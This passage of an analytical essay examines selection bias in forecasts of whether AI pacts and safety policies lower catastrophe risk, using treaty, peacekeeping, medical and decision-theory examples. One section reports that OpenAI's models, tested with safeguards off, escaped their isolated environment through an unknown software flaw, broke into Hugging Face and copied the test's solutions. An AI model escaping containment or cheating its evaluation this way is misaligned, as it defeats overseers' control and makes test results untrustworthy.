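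Research on treaties has the same problem. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 statistical models from sixteen studies to see whether membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor appeared to affect outcomes that had little or nothing to do with it. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in 34% of cases, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. Results for a treaty on trade in endangered species were about as bad. Countries that join treaties seem to differ from other countries in many ways that standard controls miss.

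Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the Article VIII data with a selection model that makes weaker assumptions about the unmeasured factors, and found both screening and constraint. The constraint was smaller than Simmons first estimated, but it lasted much longer. This is probably the best reading of the dispute, although the size of the constraint is still uncertain. Even the largest estimate, 27 points, is little more than half of the raw 50-point gap.

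### An agreement to halt or slow AI

A forecaster should expect at least as much selection in an agreement between the United States and China to limit the computing power used to train AI models. The two governments would sign only if each found the limit acceptable. Perfect compliance in the first two years would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement was constraining anyone.

It would help to know what training runs companies had planned just before the talks began. If the limit is higher than any run planned for the next three years, the agreement resembles the missile freeze of 1972. A government might also sign because its own laboratories have hit a technical obstacle that its rival doesn't know about. Spending on training would then have slowed before the signature, much as countries eased restrictions on payments before they accepted the IMF's Article VIII.

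The best way to distinguish constraint from screening is to observe what happens after the original willingness has gone. For example, an American president who campaigned against the agreement might take office, or a Chinese laboratory might find a cheap way to overtake everyone else. If the limit still holds, and a similar government without an agreement would have gone ahead, the agreement is constraining. If training runs pass the limit within months, the agreement mostly reflected what the previous leaders wanted.

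A later matching study by Warren and co-authors found that when a country's executive shifts to the left or the right, its likelihood of complying with the IMF's Article VIII changes. Some signatories never complied during the 31 years that Simmons studied. The Dominican Republic, for example, was bound by the article throughout and had restrictions every year.

Even an agreement that passes this test might not reduce the risk of catastrophe by much. The treaty studies measure whether governments do what they promised, but a forecaster also needs to estimate whether a limit on training makes catastrophe less likely.

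### A company safety policy

Companies offer more chances for comparison, but comparing them can mislead in different ways as a policy spreads. In an invented industry of twelve companies, four are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, and eight are careless and have a 20% chance. A policy of testing models before release cuts the risk by a fifth in any company that adopts it, to 4% or 16%. The careful companies adopt it first, and four of the careless ones follow later.

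| Companies with the policy | Average risk with the policy | Risk in the other companies | Gap | Part due to the policy | Part due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four careful | 4% | 20% | 16 points | 1 point | 15 points |
| Four careful, four careless | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

The policy looks very effective at first, when only careful companies have adopted it. A regulator who attributed the whole 16-point gap to the policy would expect a careless company's incident rate to fall from 20% to 4% if it were forced to adopt it, but the rate would fall only to 16%. Once careless companies adopt the policy, the gap shrinks and the policy appears to become less effective, although it now prevents more incidents than before.

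Cases where following the policy would hurt the company help separate constraint from screening. For example, a model might fail its safety test a week before a competitor's launch, leaving the company to either delay the release or rewrite the test. A delay is good evidence of constraint if the company released models in similar circumstances before it had the policy. If it had always held back such models, it only wrote down an existing habit when it adopted the policy. If the company never faces such a case, its clean record is compatible with either explanation.

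Evidence from companies that adopted the policy under outside pressure would be even more useful. If a large customer or a new law forces careless companies to adopt it, their caution can't explain why they have it. Researchers could then compare the change in these companies' incident rate with the change over the same period in companies that the requirement didn't affect. They would need to count only incidents that outsiders can see, because a company that starts testing its models properly will probably also report more problems.

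### When the strategy creates the willingness

A strategy may itself produce some of the willingness that the argument so far treats as existing beforehand. Negotiators who meet every month for two years may come to trust each other, and a government that wants to join an agreement may reform itself to qualify.

Simmons and Hopkins objected that if governments removed restrictions because they planned to sign Article VIII and cared about their reputation afterwards, the fall in restrictions before signature was an effect of the treaty. On that view, even the original estimate was too low. Von Stein had considered this possibility and thought it unlikely. The IMF pressed countries to remove restrictions first and usually raised the treaty only later. Signatories were more likely to restrict payments in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which would be odd for a government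 protecting its reputation. The lasting difference between eventual signatories and countries that never signed also suggests that the two groups differed from the start.

These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out a simpler effect. A government might reform its policies just to join, then loosen them. The entry requirement would then have changed its behaviour even if the promise had no effect after it joined. Von Stein left open when the prospect of membership is enough to make a non-compliant country comply.

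The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates the mistake this can cause. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two governments open talks on AI. The governments have a 20% chance of coming to trust each other without talks and a 60% chance if they hold talks. Talks have no other effect. The risk of catastrophe is 10% with trust and 30% without it.

With talks: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

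Without talks: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

Opening talks therefore reduces the risk by 8 percentage points. Suppose an analyst worries about favourable selection and compares only worlds with the same level of trust. The risk is 10% in trusting worlds and 30% in distrustful ones, with or without talks. This correction removes the whole effect from the estimate, because the talks reduce risk by increasing trust.

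The analyst should instead correct for how much the governments trusted each other before anyone proposed talks, because governments that already trust each other are probably more likely to start them. The talks cannot have caused this earlier trust, so correcting for it removes selection without removing the talks' effect.

Whether trust built during talks counts as an effect depends on which decision the forecast is about. If the decision is whether to sign a finished agreement, that trust already exists and would lower the risk even if the signing fell through, so it belongs to the baseline. If the decision is whether to seek an agreement at all, the trust is part of the benefit, and the right comparison is with futures in which nobody proposed the talks.

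## Strategies adopted in response to danger

Trust and competence make a deal easier to reach and also lower the baseline risk. Fear also makes a deal easier to reach, but governments often have good reason to be afraid. If they slow AI development mainly in futures where AI systems have begun to escape control, the futures with a slowdown will be more dangerous on average than those without one. A strategy that helps could then look useless or even harmful.

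Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, where an indication is a doctor's reason for prescribing a treatment. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin. Doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so heart attacks may be more common among patients on insulin even if the drug causes none of them.

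The pattern of harm sometimes reveals confounding. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a preliminary analysis of Finnish men in which those taking diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, died of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of those who did not. The ratio was highest, at 3.2, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less before the study ended. If diuretics were causing the deaths, the ratio would normally rise with dose and duration. It seems more likely that doctors were prescribing them to treat complications in men who were already dying.

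### A policy that helps everywhere but looks harmful

The numbers in this example are invented. In high-hazard worlds, 25% of the total, the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a certain policy and 40% with it. In low-hazard worlds, the other 75%, it is 10% without the policy and 5% with it. Governments adopt the policy in 60% of high-hazard worlds and 10% of low-hazard ones, and within each kind of world luck decides which. Out of 4,000 worlds:

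| Kind of world | Policy adopted? | Worlds | Catastrophes with the policy | Catastrophes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-hazard | Yes | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Low-hazard | Yes | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| High-hazard | No | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Low-hazard | No | 2,700 | 135 | 270 |

Catastrophe occurs in 255 of the 900 adopting worlds (28.3%) and in 510 of the 3,100 others (16.5%). The policy cut risk in the adopting worlds by 15 points, since 390 of them (43.3%) would have ended in catastrophe without it. Their risk is still about 12 points higher than that of the other worlds because their baseline risk was about 27 points higher. Someone who read the two forecasts causally would wrongly attribute the 12-point difference to the policy. If every world had the policy, the overall risk would be 13.8%, and if none had it, 22.5%.

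Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox: a comparison points one way within every subgroup and the other way when the subgroups are combined. Each conditional forecast is an average over the two kinds of world, but with different weights:

Given adoption: 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 5% = 28.3%

Otherwise: 4/31 × 60% + 27/31 × 10% = 16.5%

Two thirds of the adopting worlds are high-hazard, compared with about one in eight of the rest. The average for adopting worlds therefore mostly reflects how dangerous high-hazard worlds remain with the policy, while the average for the rest mostly reflects how safe low-hazard worlds are without it.

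A smaller difference in adoption rates would also hide the policy's benefit. If governments adopted the policy in 25% of high-hazard worlds and still in 10% of low-hazard ones, both forecasts would be about 20.9% and the policy would appear to do nothing. If they adopted it in more than 25% of high-hazard worlds, it would look harmful.

The separate figures are the right ones to use here because the hazard exists before governments decide. The arithmetic alone cannot establish that they are right. If the policy worked by changing the hazard, comparing worlds with the same hazard would leave out part of the policy's effect, as happened with the trust that governments built during talks.

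In practice, nobody knows for certain which kind of world they are in. Suppose experts label each world "alarming" or "reassuring", and are right 80% of the time about each kind. The risk is 36.1% with the policy and 28.6% without it in worlds they call alarming, and 16.7% with it and 11.8% without it in worlds they call reassuring. So the policy still looks harmful in both groups after a fairly good adjustment for danger. If the experts are right 90% of the time, it looks roughly useless. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, used simulations to study this problem in intensive care, where researchers may not adjust adequately for how ill patients are.

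Private judgement makes adjustment even harder, as with the company that kept its test results to itself. According to *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of guidelines for drug research, epidemiologists have called the bias "intractable". Doctors choose treatments based on their private expectations of how patients will do.

### Where peacekeepers go

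This bias can also affect evaluations of real policies. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, studied 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the Second World War. Fighting resumed in 42% of the cases without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them. It resumed in 43% of the cases with a United Nations (UN) mission and 40% of those without one. None of these differences was statistically significant, and someone relying only on these comparisons would probably have advised spending the money elsewhere.

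Fortna saw that the bias could run in either direction. The raw figures would overstate the benefits of peacekeeping if the UN followed analysts' frequent advice to send troops only where there is "peace to keep", and would understate them if it sent troops where the danger is greatest.

Fortna found that peacekeepers operating with the consent of the warring parties tended to go to the harder cases. Peace usually lasts longer when one side has won outright, but peacekeepers went to only 11% of the wars that ended that way, compared with more than 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Countries with large armies, which might have been less likely to return to war, rarely received a mission. A formal treaty did not make a mission more likely. Fortna compared this with medicine, where sicker patients are more likely to receive care.

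Her list of cases after the Cold War shows how much the outcome of the war matters:

| How the war ended | Fighting resumed without UN peacekeepers | Fighting resumed with UN peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Victory for one side | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 2 |
| No clear winner | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All cases | 11 of 30 (37%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Across all cases, UN peacekeepers appear to make no difference. But among wars with no clear winner, peace failed in half of the cases without peacekeepers and about a third of the cases with them. Only two wars that ended in victory had UN troops, which is too few for a comparison.

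Fortna then used a survival model, which estimates the risk that war resumes at a given time if peace has lasted until then. The model controlled for the war's outcome, length and death toll, the country's wealth and army, and several other conditions. After the Cold War, the risk was almost 70% lower while peacekeepers were present, and 84% lower when Fortna also credited missions with peace that held after they left. For UN missions alone, the risk was about half as high while they were in the country.

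Some of the difference from the raw figures arises because the raw comparison treats a war that resumed after 26 years the same as one that resumed within months, while a survival model accounts for timing. The post-Cold War estimates also rest on only about 50 cases, which is few for a model with eleven variables. Over the whole period since 1947, the reduction while peacekeepers were present was about a third and could have been due to chance.

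Later research has supported the claim about where missions go. Ruggeri, Dorussen and Gizelis, in *On the Frontline Every Day?*, treat the UN's tendency to take on hard cases as established and ask whether its troops go to the dangerous parts of a country or stay in the safer ones. The same selection could therefore also occur within each mission.

Fortna could adjust only for conditions she could measure. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Christopher Mikulaschek instead studied peacekeepers whose deployment depended partly on chance. According to Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy, temporary seats on the UN Security Council change hands regularly, and its presidency rotates every month in alphabetical order. Both are related to the size of missions, but alphabetical order is unrelated to how dangerous a war is. Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that the peacekeepers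 helped to protect civilians, which is a different outcome from whether peace lasts.

### Lockdowns and state laws

In 2020, governments tended to order lockdowns when they expected many deaths from COVID-19. A forecaster who was sure that lockdowns save lives could still have predicted more deaths in a country about to impose one than in a country whose government saw no need. Deaths also lag infections by several weeks, so they usually kept rising after the order, which made lockdowns look worse in a before-and-after comparison. But many people began to stay at home before their governments told them to, which would have slowed infections somewhat even without a lockdown. A comparison that ignored this would overstate the lockdown's benefit.

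Economists face a similar problem when they use differences between American states to estimate a law's effects. Besley and Case (2000) pointed out in *Unnatural Experiments?* that if states make policy in response to economic and political conditions, a researcher may need to identify and control for whatever led to the policy change. Their example was workers' compensation, the benefits for people injured at work.

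Difference-in-differences, a common method, compares the change in a state that altered its law with the change over the same period in a state that did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the states, but not the effect of a new development that prompted the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employment falls by 3% in a state that has just raised benefits and by 1% in its neighbour. The estimated effect of the benefits is then a fall of 2 percentage points. But if the legislature raised them because the state's main industry was failing, and employment would have fallen by 2.5% anyway, the benefits caused only half a point of the fall.

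Besley and Case contrasted this with a method that uses political variables as instruments to isolate the changes in benefits unrelated to the state of the economy. But politics may affect employment in other ways, because a legislature that raises benefits may also raise taxes or the minimum wage.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the calls to slow down

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued before the summer of 2026 that a durable system for governing AI might emerge only in response to a crisis. Events that summer partly tested this claim. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards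 switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and copied the test's solutions from its database.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures, and the count soon passed 1,200. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the statement came "in the wake of" the break-in and that the break-in appeared to have caused widespread alarm.

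But the statement does not mention the break-in. Its stated reason is that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it cited its research from the previous month on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI also wrote of a future acceleration. The organisers may well have started before OpenAI's announcement, since a week is a short time to get rival companies to agree on a text and to collect more than a thousand signatures.

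Others had already asked for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism on 4 June, when it disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. Demonstrators marched through San Francisco on 11 July under the name "Stop the AI Race".

The break-in mattered to some people. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause model training. One OpenAI employee who signed the statement wrote that "recent events" had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought.

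In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". They blamed the rush to build highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety. By 12 September, both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for development to slow down (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) attributes the public attention that month to a resignation at Anthropic as well as the break-in.

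Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and the second was the break-in. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, called the break-in its "motivating incident" and quoted Amodei's warning that a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. A reader who saw only the commentary would probably overestimate how much the break-in influenced Amodei.

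In a sequel that November, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That provision would fit the Hugging Face case, but this doesn't establish that the case prompted it.

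The break-in probably increased support for ideas that were already circulating. Whether it caused a given proposal matters less for a conditional forecast than one might expect, because the other main reason proponents gave, the approaching automation of AI research, is also a danger. If governments adopt a pact for either reason, they will do so more often in high-hazard worlds.

How much more often dangerous worlds adopt a strategy depends on how closely frightening events track the underlying hazard. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argued that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. On that view, the break-in revealed an existing capability to people who hadn't been following the tests. Whether such a warning shot (a serious but survivable incident that makes governments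 or companies more willing to act) happens depends partly on luck. Two worlds may be equally dangerous, but the models may find the software flaw and get caught in only one of them. If only that world adopts a pact, the difference in adoption creates no bias. But incidents are presumably more common in more dangerous worlds, so some bias will remain.

### Two biases in one pact

The United States and China will agree to a pact only if both governments have a reason to act and enough trust in each other. Danger can be that reason, which makes the worlds with a pact riskier, while trust makes them safer. The following example, again with invented numbers, has four equally common kinds of world and a pact that has no effect.

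| Kind of world | Risk of catastrophe | Adoption if danger matters most | Adoption if trust matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, trusting | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Dangerous, hostile | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Safer, trusting | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Safer, hostile | 15% | 2% | 1% |

If governments sign mainly because of danger, the risk is 40.0% given adoption and 27.4% otherwise, so the useless pact looks harmful. If they sign mainly because of trust, the risk is 25.1% given adoption and 31.5% otherwise, so the same pact looks helpful. Two forecasters could agree about the risk in every kind of world, and agree that the pact is useless, but report gaps with opposite signs because they disagree about why governments sign.

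A single event can be evidence of higher risk and also prompt precautions that lower it. The break-in was evidence that AI systems were harder to contain than some people had hoped, but it also led OpenAI to pause training and tighten its controls, which would reduce risk even without a pact. Public alarm can also accompany either higher or lower risk. In the first invented example, the alarmed worlds were safer than the indifferent ones because people there took precautions. They could equally have been more dangerous, if people were alarmed because their AI systems kept escaping.

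Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for several possible futures after the employees' statement appeared. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* described him as substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo said he was responding largely to that day's news, but also to other evidence from the previous two months, a period that included the break-in. Because good news about willingness and bad news about danger arrived almost together, readers cannot tell from his revised probabilities how much each contributed.

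The direction of the bias also depends on when someone makes the forecast. In June 2026, a forecaster comparing futures with and without a pact had to allow for the possibility that an incident like the break-in would lead to one. By December, the break-in had happened in every future still possible, so it could no longer make the futures with a pact more dangerous than those without one. Only dangers the forecaster doesn't yet know about can still create that difference. Someone who expects governments to sign after a much worse incident should therefore expect the pact to look worse than it is, while someone who expects them to sign because relations between Washington and Beijing improve should expect it to look better than it is.

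## Which worlds the estimate should describe

A forecaster who has removed the selection bias from an estimate still has to decide which worlds it covers, because a pact may help more in some than in others. In the first invented example, the pact reduced risk by 10 points in alarmed worlds and 5 in indifferent ones. The average reduction was 6.5 points over all worlds and 9.1 over the worlds that adopted the pact. A third figure covers the marginal worlds, where a small push decides whether governments adopt it.

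The right figure depends on the question. For an investor who wants to know how dangerous the world will be after governments sign the pact, it is the conditional forecast of 14.7%. That forecast can include selection because the investor will use it only if governments have signed. If the investor later asks how much the pact reduced the danger, the answer is the 9.1-point effect in worlds that adopt it.

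A government about to decide should start from the average over all worlds and then drop the worlds that don't match what it knows about its situation. It should expect the pact to remove 6.5 points if it has no idea which kind of world it is in, and 10 if it knows that its officials and public are alarmed.

An advocate or funder can only make a strategy's adoption somewhat more likely. In most worlds, their campaign would not change whether the strategy is adopted, so the estimate should describe only the worlds where it would.

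### Ranking worlds by reluctance

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described workers who choose between hunting and fishing. If they all choose the trade that pays them better, those who fish will gain more from fishing than the average worker would. The Roy model is now a standard way to think about people who select themselves into a treatment.

*Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Heckman and Vytlacil, 2005) uses a more general version that includes the drawbacks of a choice. In its example, a student goes to college if the extra earnings outweigh the drawbacks, which include tuition and the student's dislike of studying. Researchers can look up tuition but usually cannot observe the dislike. Two students with the same test scores and family income may therefore choose differently, and college may be worth more to one than to the other.

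Imagine lining up all the students who look alike to a researcher in order of reluctance, from 0 for the one who needs the least encouragement to 1 for the one who needs the most. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect at one place in the line:

MTE(x, u) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x, U = u)

Here E is the average, X is the characteristics the researcher can observe, and U is a student's place in the line. The other effects are averages of this one with different weights. The average effect for everyone weights all places equally, while the effect on those who attend college gives more weight to the students more willing to go. The effect of a small push depends on the students who were just short of going.

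Suppose that alarmed governments vary in how reluctant they are to sign a pact, and that the more reluctant ones enforce it less well. In this invented case, the pact removes 15 points of risk for the most willing government and 5 for the most reluctant, with the reduction falling steadily in between, so the average is still 10. If the most willing half sign, the pact removes an average of 12.5 points for the signatories. A campaign that then raises adoption from 50% to 55% reaches governments for which the pact removes about 9.8 points. If 90% had already signed, the pact would remove only about 5.8 points for each government in the next 5%, though the average for existing signatories would be 10.5.

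Governments may not sort themselves this way, since they sign treaties for votes or trade as well as for safety. But there is reason to expect some variation in effects. Heckman and Vytlacil report that studies of schooling, job training and migration commonly found effects that varied with how reluctant people were to take part, although studies of union membership were an exception.

### What a campaign achieves

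In the original example, luck decides which alarmed worlds adopt the pact and which indifferent ones do, so reluctance within each kind doesn't matter. Suppose a campaign adds 5 percentage points of adoption in both. Adoption rises from 50% to 55% in alarmed worlds and from 5% to 10% in indifferent ones. Out of 4,000 worlds, the campaign moves 60 alarmed and 140 indifferent ones to adopt:

60 × 10% + 140 × 5% = 6 + 7 = 13 catastrophes prevented

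The total falls from 1,293 catastrophes to 1,280, a reduction in risk of 0.325 percentage points. A funder who took the raw gap of 21.6 points as the pact's effect would multiply it by the 5-point rise in adoption and expect a reduction of 1.08 points, or about 43 catastrophes prevented. That is impossible because the pact never lowers a world's risk by more than 10 points, so adopting it in 200 more worlds can prevent at most 20 catastrophes.

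The mistake could change what the funder pays for. If safety research at the same price would cut total risk by 0.5 points, the funder relying on the raw gap would choose the campaign, even though the research would reduce risk more.

Campaigns that move the same number of worlds can also differ in value, depending on which worlds they move:

| Where the campaign works | Alarmed worlds moved | Indifferent worlds moved | Fall in total risk |
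|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rise in both kinds | 60 | 140 | 0.325 points |
| Rise in proportion to existing adoption | 162 | 38 | 0.45 points |
| Alarmed worlds only | 200 | 0 | 0.50 points |
| Indifferent worlds only | 0 | 200 | 0.25 points |

Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2009), in *Evaluating Marginal Policy Changes and the Average Effect of Treatment for Individuals*, found a similar dependence in data on white American men. They estimated how much a year of college raised wages for men whom a small policy change would bring into college. The gain was roughly 14% if the policy raised everyone's chance of attending by the same amount, and roughly 9% if it raised everyone's chance in the same proportion. A proportional increase has the most effect on men whose observed characteristics already make college likely, and those among them who still don't attend tend to be unusually reluctant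 and to gain less. In the pact example, the proportional increase is the better one because it goes mainly to alarmed worlds, where the pact works best.

When governments act out of fear, the raw gap can have the wrong sign. In the earlier example with high-hazard and low-hazard worlds, a campaign that raised adoption by 5 points in both kinds would cut total risk by about 0.44 points. But catastrophe was about 12 points more common in adopting worlds, so a funder who relied on the gap would expect the campaign to raise risk by about 0.6 points and would refuse to pay for it.

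All these calculations assume that the campaign changes only whether governments adopt the pact. Heckman and Vytlacil make the same assumption about tuition, which may affect who goes to college without changing what college does for them. A political campaign could easily violate this assumption. Advocates might win reluctant governments over by giving up surprise inspections, which would weaken the pact for everyone. Or they might alarm the public so much that companies become more careful even where the pact fails. The calculation would leave out that benefit of the campaign.

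Their method also requires that a push never draw some people in while driving others away. Suppose the campaign raises adoption by 5 points in alarmed worlds but provokes a backlash that lowers it by 5 points in indifferent ones. It then prevents 6 catastrophes and causes 7. The pact still reduces risk wherever governments adopt it, but the campaign slightly increases the total number of catastrophes.

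Still, the marginal effect may be the easiest of the three to estimate. Carneiro and colleagues show that it requires data only on people who could plausibly either attend college or not, whereas the average over everyone also requires data on people who would almost never attend. Forecasters are probably in a similar position. They can say something useful about a summit that narrowly fails, but they would find it much harder to imagine a working pact between governments that refuse to speak to each other.

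### Newcomb's problem

Some philosophers dispute the advice that a deciding government should start from all worlds and use the interventional probability. Evidential decision theorists think a decider should use conditional probabilities and choose the act that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, the decider considers only what the act would bring about.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone.

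*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) works through a case in which the predictor is right nine times out of ten. By conditional probabilities, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. But the money is already either in the box or not. If p is the chance that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

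In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that a rational person asks what would happen if they performed each act. They distinguish an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting what the person wants, and argue that only usefulness should guide a choice. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes.

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, similarly accuses the evidential theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In Lewis's version, the decider lists the ways outcomes might depend on the choice and weights each by how likely it was before the choice. For the pact, this gives the same interventional probabilities as before, 27.5% with it and 34% without.

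A government that followed the conditional forecasts instead would still sign, but it would greatly overestimate the benefit. It would also sign in the variant where the pact does harm, because signing would be evidence that it was in a better world. In the example with high-hazard and low-hazard worlds, it would refuse a policy that lowers the risk in every world.

Evidentialists answer that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. They ask why followers of causal decision theory end up poorer if the theory is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causalists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Some also concede that it would be rational to become the kind of person who takes one box before the prediction is made.

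Evidentialists have a point about Newcomb's problem, where people who choose the option that would be better news do tend to end up richer. It is less clear that their reasoning applies to the pact. Worlds in which a government signs the harmful version are safer on average than worlds in which it doesn't, but they would be safer still if it hadn't signed. Alarmed governments did better because of precautions they were already taking, and an indifferent government cannot gain those precautions by signing too.

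### A government that knows its own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that evidential decision theory could avoid these mistakes without using causation. A choice is evidence about something beyond the decider's control only if the two have a common cause. Eells assumed that if the decider is rational, that cause must work through the decider's beliefs and desires. A decider who already knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more from the choice, so evidential and causal decision theory then give the same advice.

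This argument is known as the tickle defence. Huttegger illustrates it with someone who feels a tickle in the left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Once they notice whether the tickle is there, they know what is in the box. Taking one box then gives them no further information, so even an evidentialist takes both.

The blogger Anders_H gives a political example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while a rebellion threatens to overthrow the ruler of North Korea. The election result has no effect on the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack, which is 2/7 whoever wins. But Clinton is more likely to win in worlds where the ruler survives, so the chance of an attack is 1/3 given a Clinton victory and 1/4 given a Bush victory. An evidentialist voter would apparently prefer Bush. If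 voters already know whether the ruler has survived, however, the chance is the same for both candidates, at 1/2 if the ruler has survived and zero if not.

Likewise, a government that knows it is alarmed faces a 10% risk if it signs the pact and a 20% risk if it doesn't. Conditional and causal probabilities both give these figures. The selection bias affects outsiders, who don't know what kind of government will sign.

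Danger works similarly, even if the government cannot observe it directly. In the high-hazard example, an outsider's forecasts make the policy look harmful even among worlds that experts labelled alarming, because governments know more about the danger than the label shows. A government that had only the label, and based its decision on nothing else, would face a 25.0% risk with the policy and a 38.6% risk without it, so it should ignore the outsider's forecasts and adopt the policy.

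The defence fails if the decider doesn't know its own motives, which was one of Lewis's objections. Governments have more trouble knowing their motives than individuals do. A president may support a pact because the intelligence service pressed for it, without knowing that the service had seen an alarming test result. The president's willingness to sign is then evidence of danger. But that evidence exists before the signing and would remain if the president changed course, so it should affect the president's estimate of the danger both with and without the pact. The best response would be to ask the intelligence service what it knows.

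Brian Skyrms raises another objection. He modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which a person leans towards whichever act currently looks better. The choice loses its value as evidence only as the person becomes certain what to do, so an evidentialist can get stuck just short of a decision. Huttegger offers other plausible models in which this doesn't happen, and concludes that evidential and causal decision theory conflict only when deciders expect not to be fully effective as agents. Many governments may be in this position, because their ministries and coalition partners don't always carry out the leadership's decisions.

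### Rivals that reason alike

A government considering a slowdown of AI development may want to treat its choice as evidence about its rivals. If officials in one capital find the case for slowing down persuasive, officials elsewhere may too. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) shows why this could matter. In Newcomb's problem, the million dollars need only depend on a process that could predict the choice, whether or not anyone uses it to make a prediction. A similar person facing the same decision can serve as that process. Some philosophers dispute that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against one of them.

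In this example, two governments can each slow down or race. The table gives invented numbers for the first government's risk of disaster, which includes both an AI catastrophe and domination by its rival.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government slows | 10% | 45% |
| Government races | 5% | 40% |

Racing lowers the government's risk by 5 percentage points whatever the rival does, yet both would be much safer if both slowed. Suppose the government believes the rival has an 80% chance of making the same choice. The government's conditional risk is then 17% if it slows and 33% if it races, so an evidentialist would slow. A causalist would race, because they think the rival's choice does not depend on the government's.

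The two theories agree if the rival can see the first government's choice and respond to it. An 80% chance that the rival also slows down is then an effect of the first government's slowdown, and a causalist should count it. A government can check for this effect by imagining that it announces a slowdown and a court blocks the order that night. If the rival would then become more likely to race, the slowdown was influencing it. The best reason to make a slowdown visible, for example by letting foreign inspectors count chips, is that the rival can then respond to it. A law that commits the government to slow down for as long as its rival does could also influence the rival.

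The two governments will often resemble each other simply because they have read the same evidence. Suppose a frightening test result becomes public, and the first government raises its estimate of the chance that the rival will slow, from 40% to 70%. Given the risks in the table, this gives a causalist no reason to slow, because racing is still 5 points safer.

But the test result may also change the table. If the government learns that racing alone carries a 15% risk instead of 5%, slowing down becomes the safer choice whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to slow. At 40%, the government faces a 31% risk if it slows and 30% if it races. At 70%, the risks are 20.5% and 22.5%. Evidence that the rival reasons the same way is then a legitimate reason to slow down under either theory. A government may get some of this evidence from how persuasive its own officials find the argument, provided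 it uses the resulting estimate for both options.

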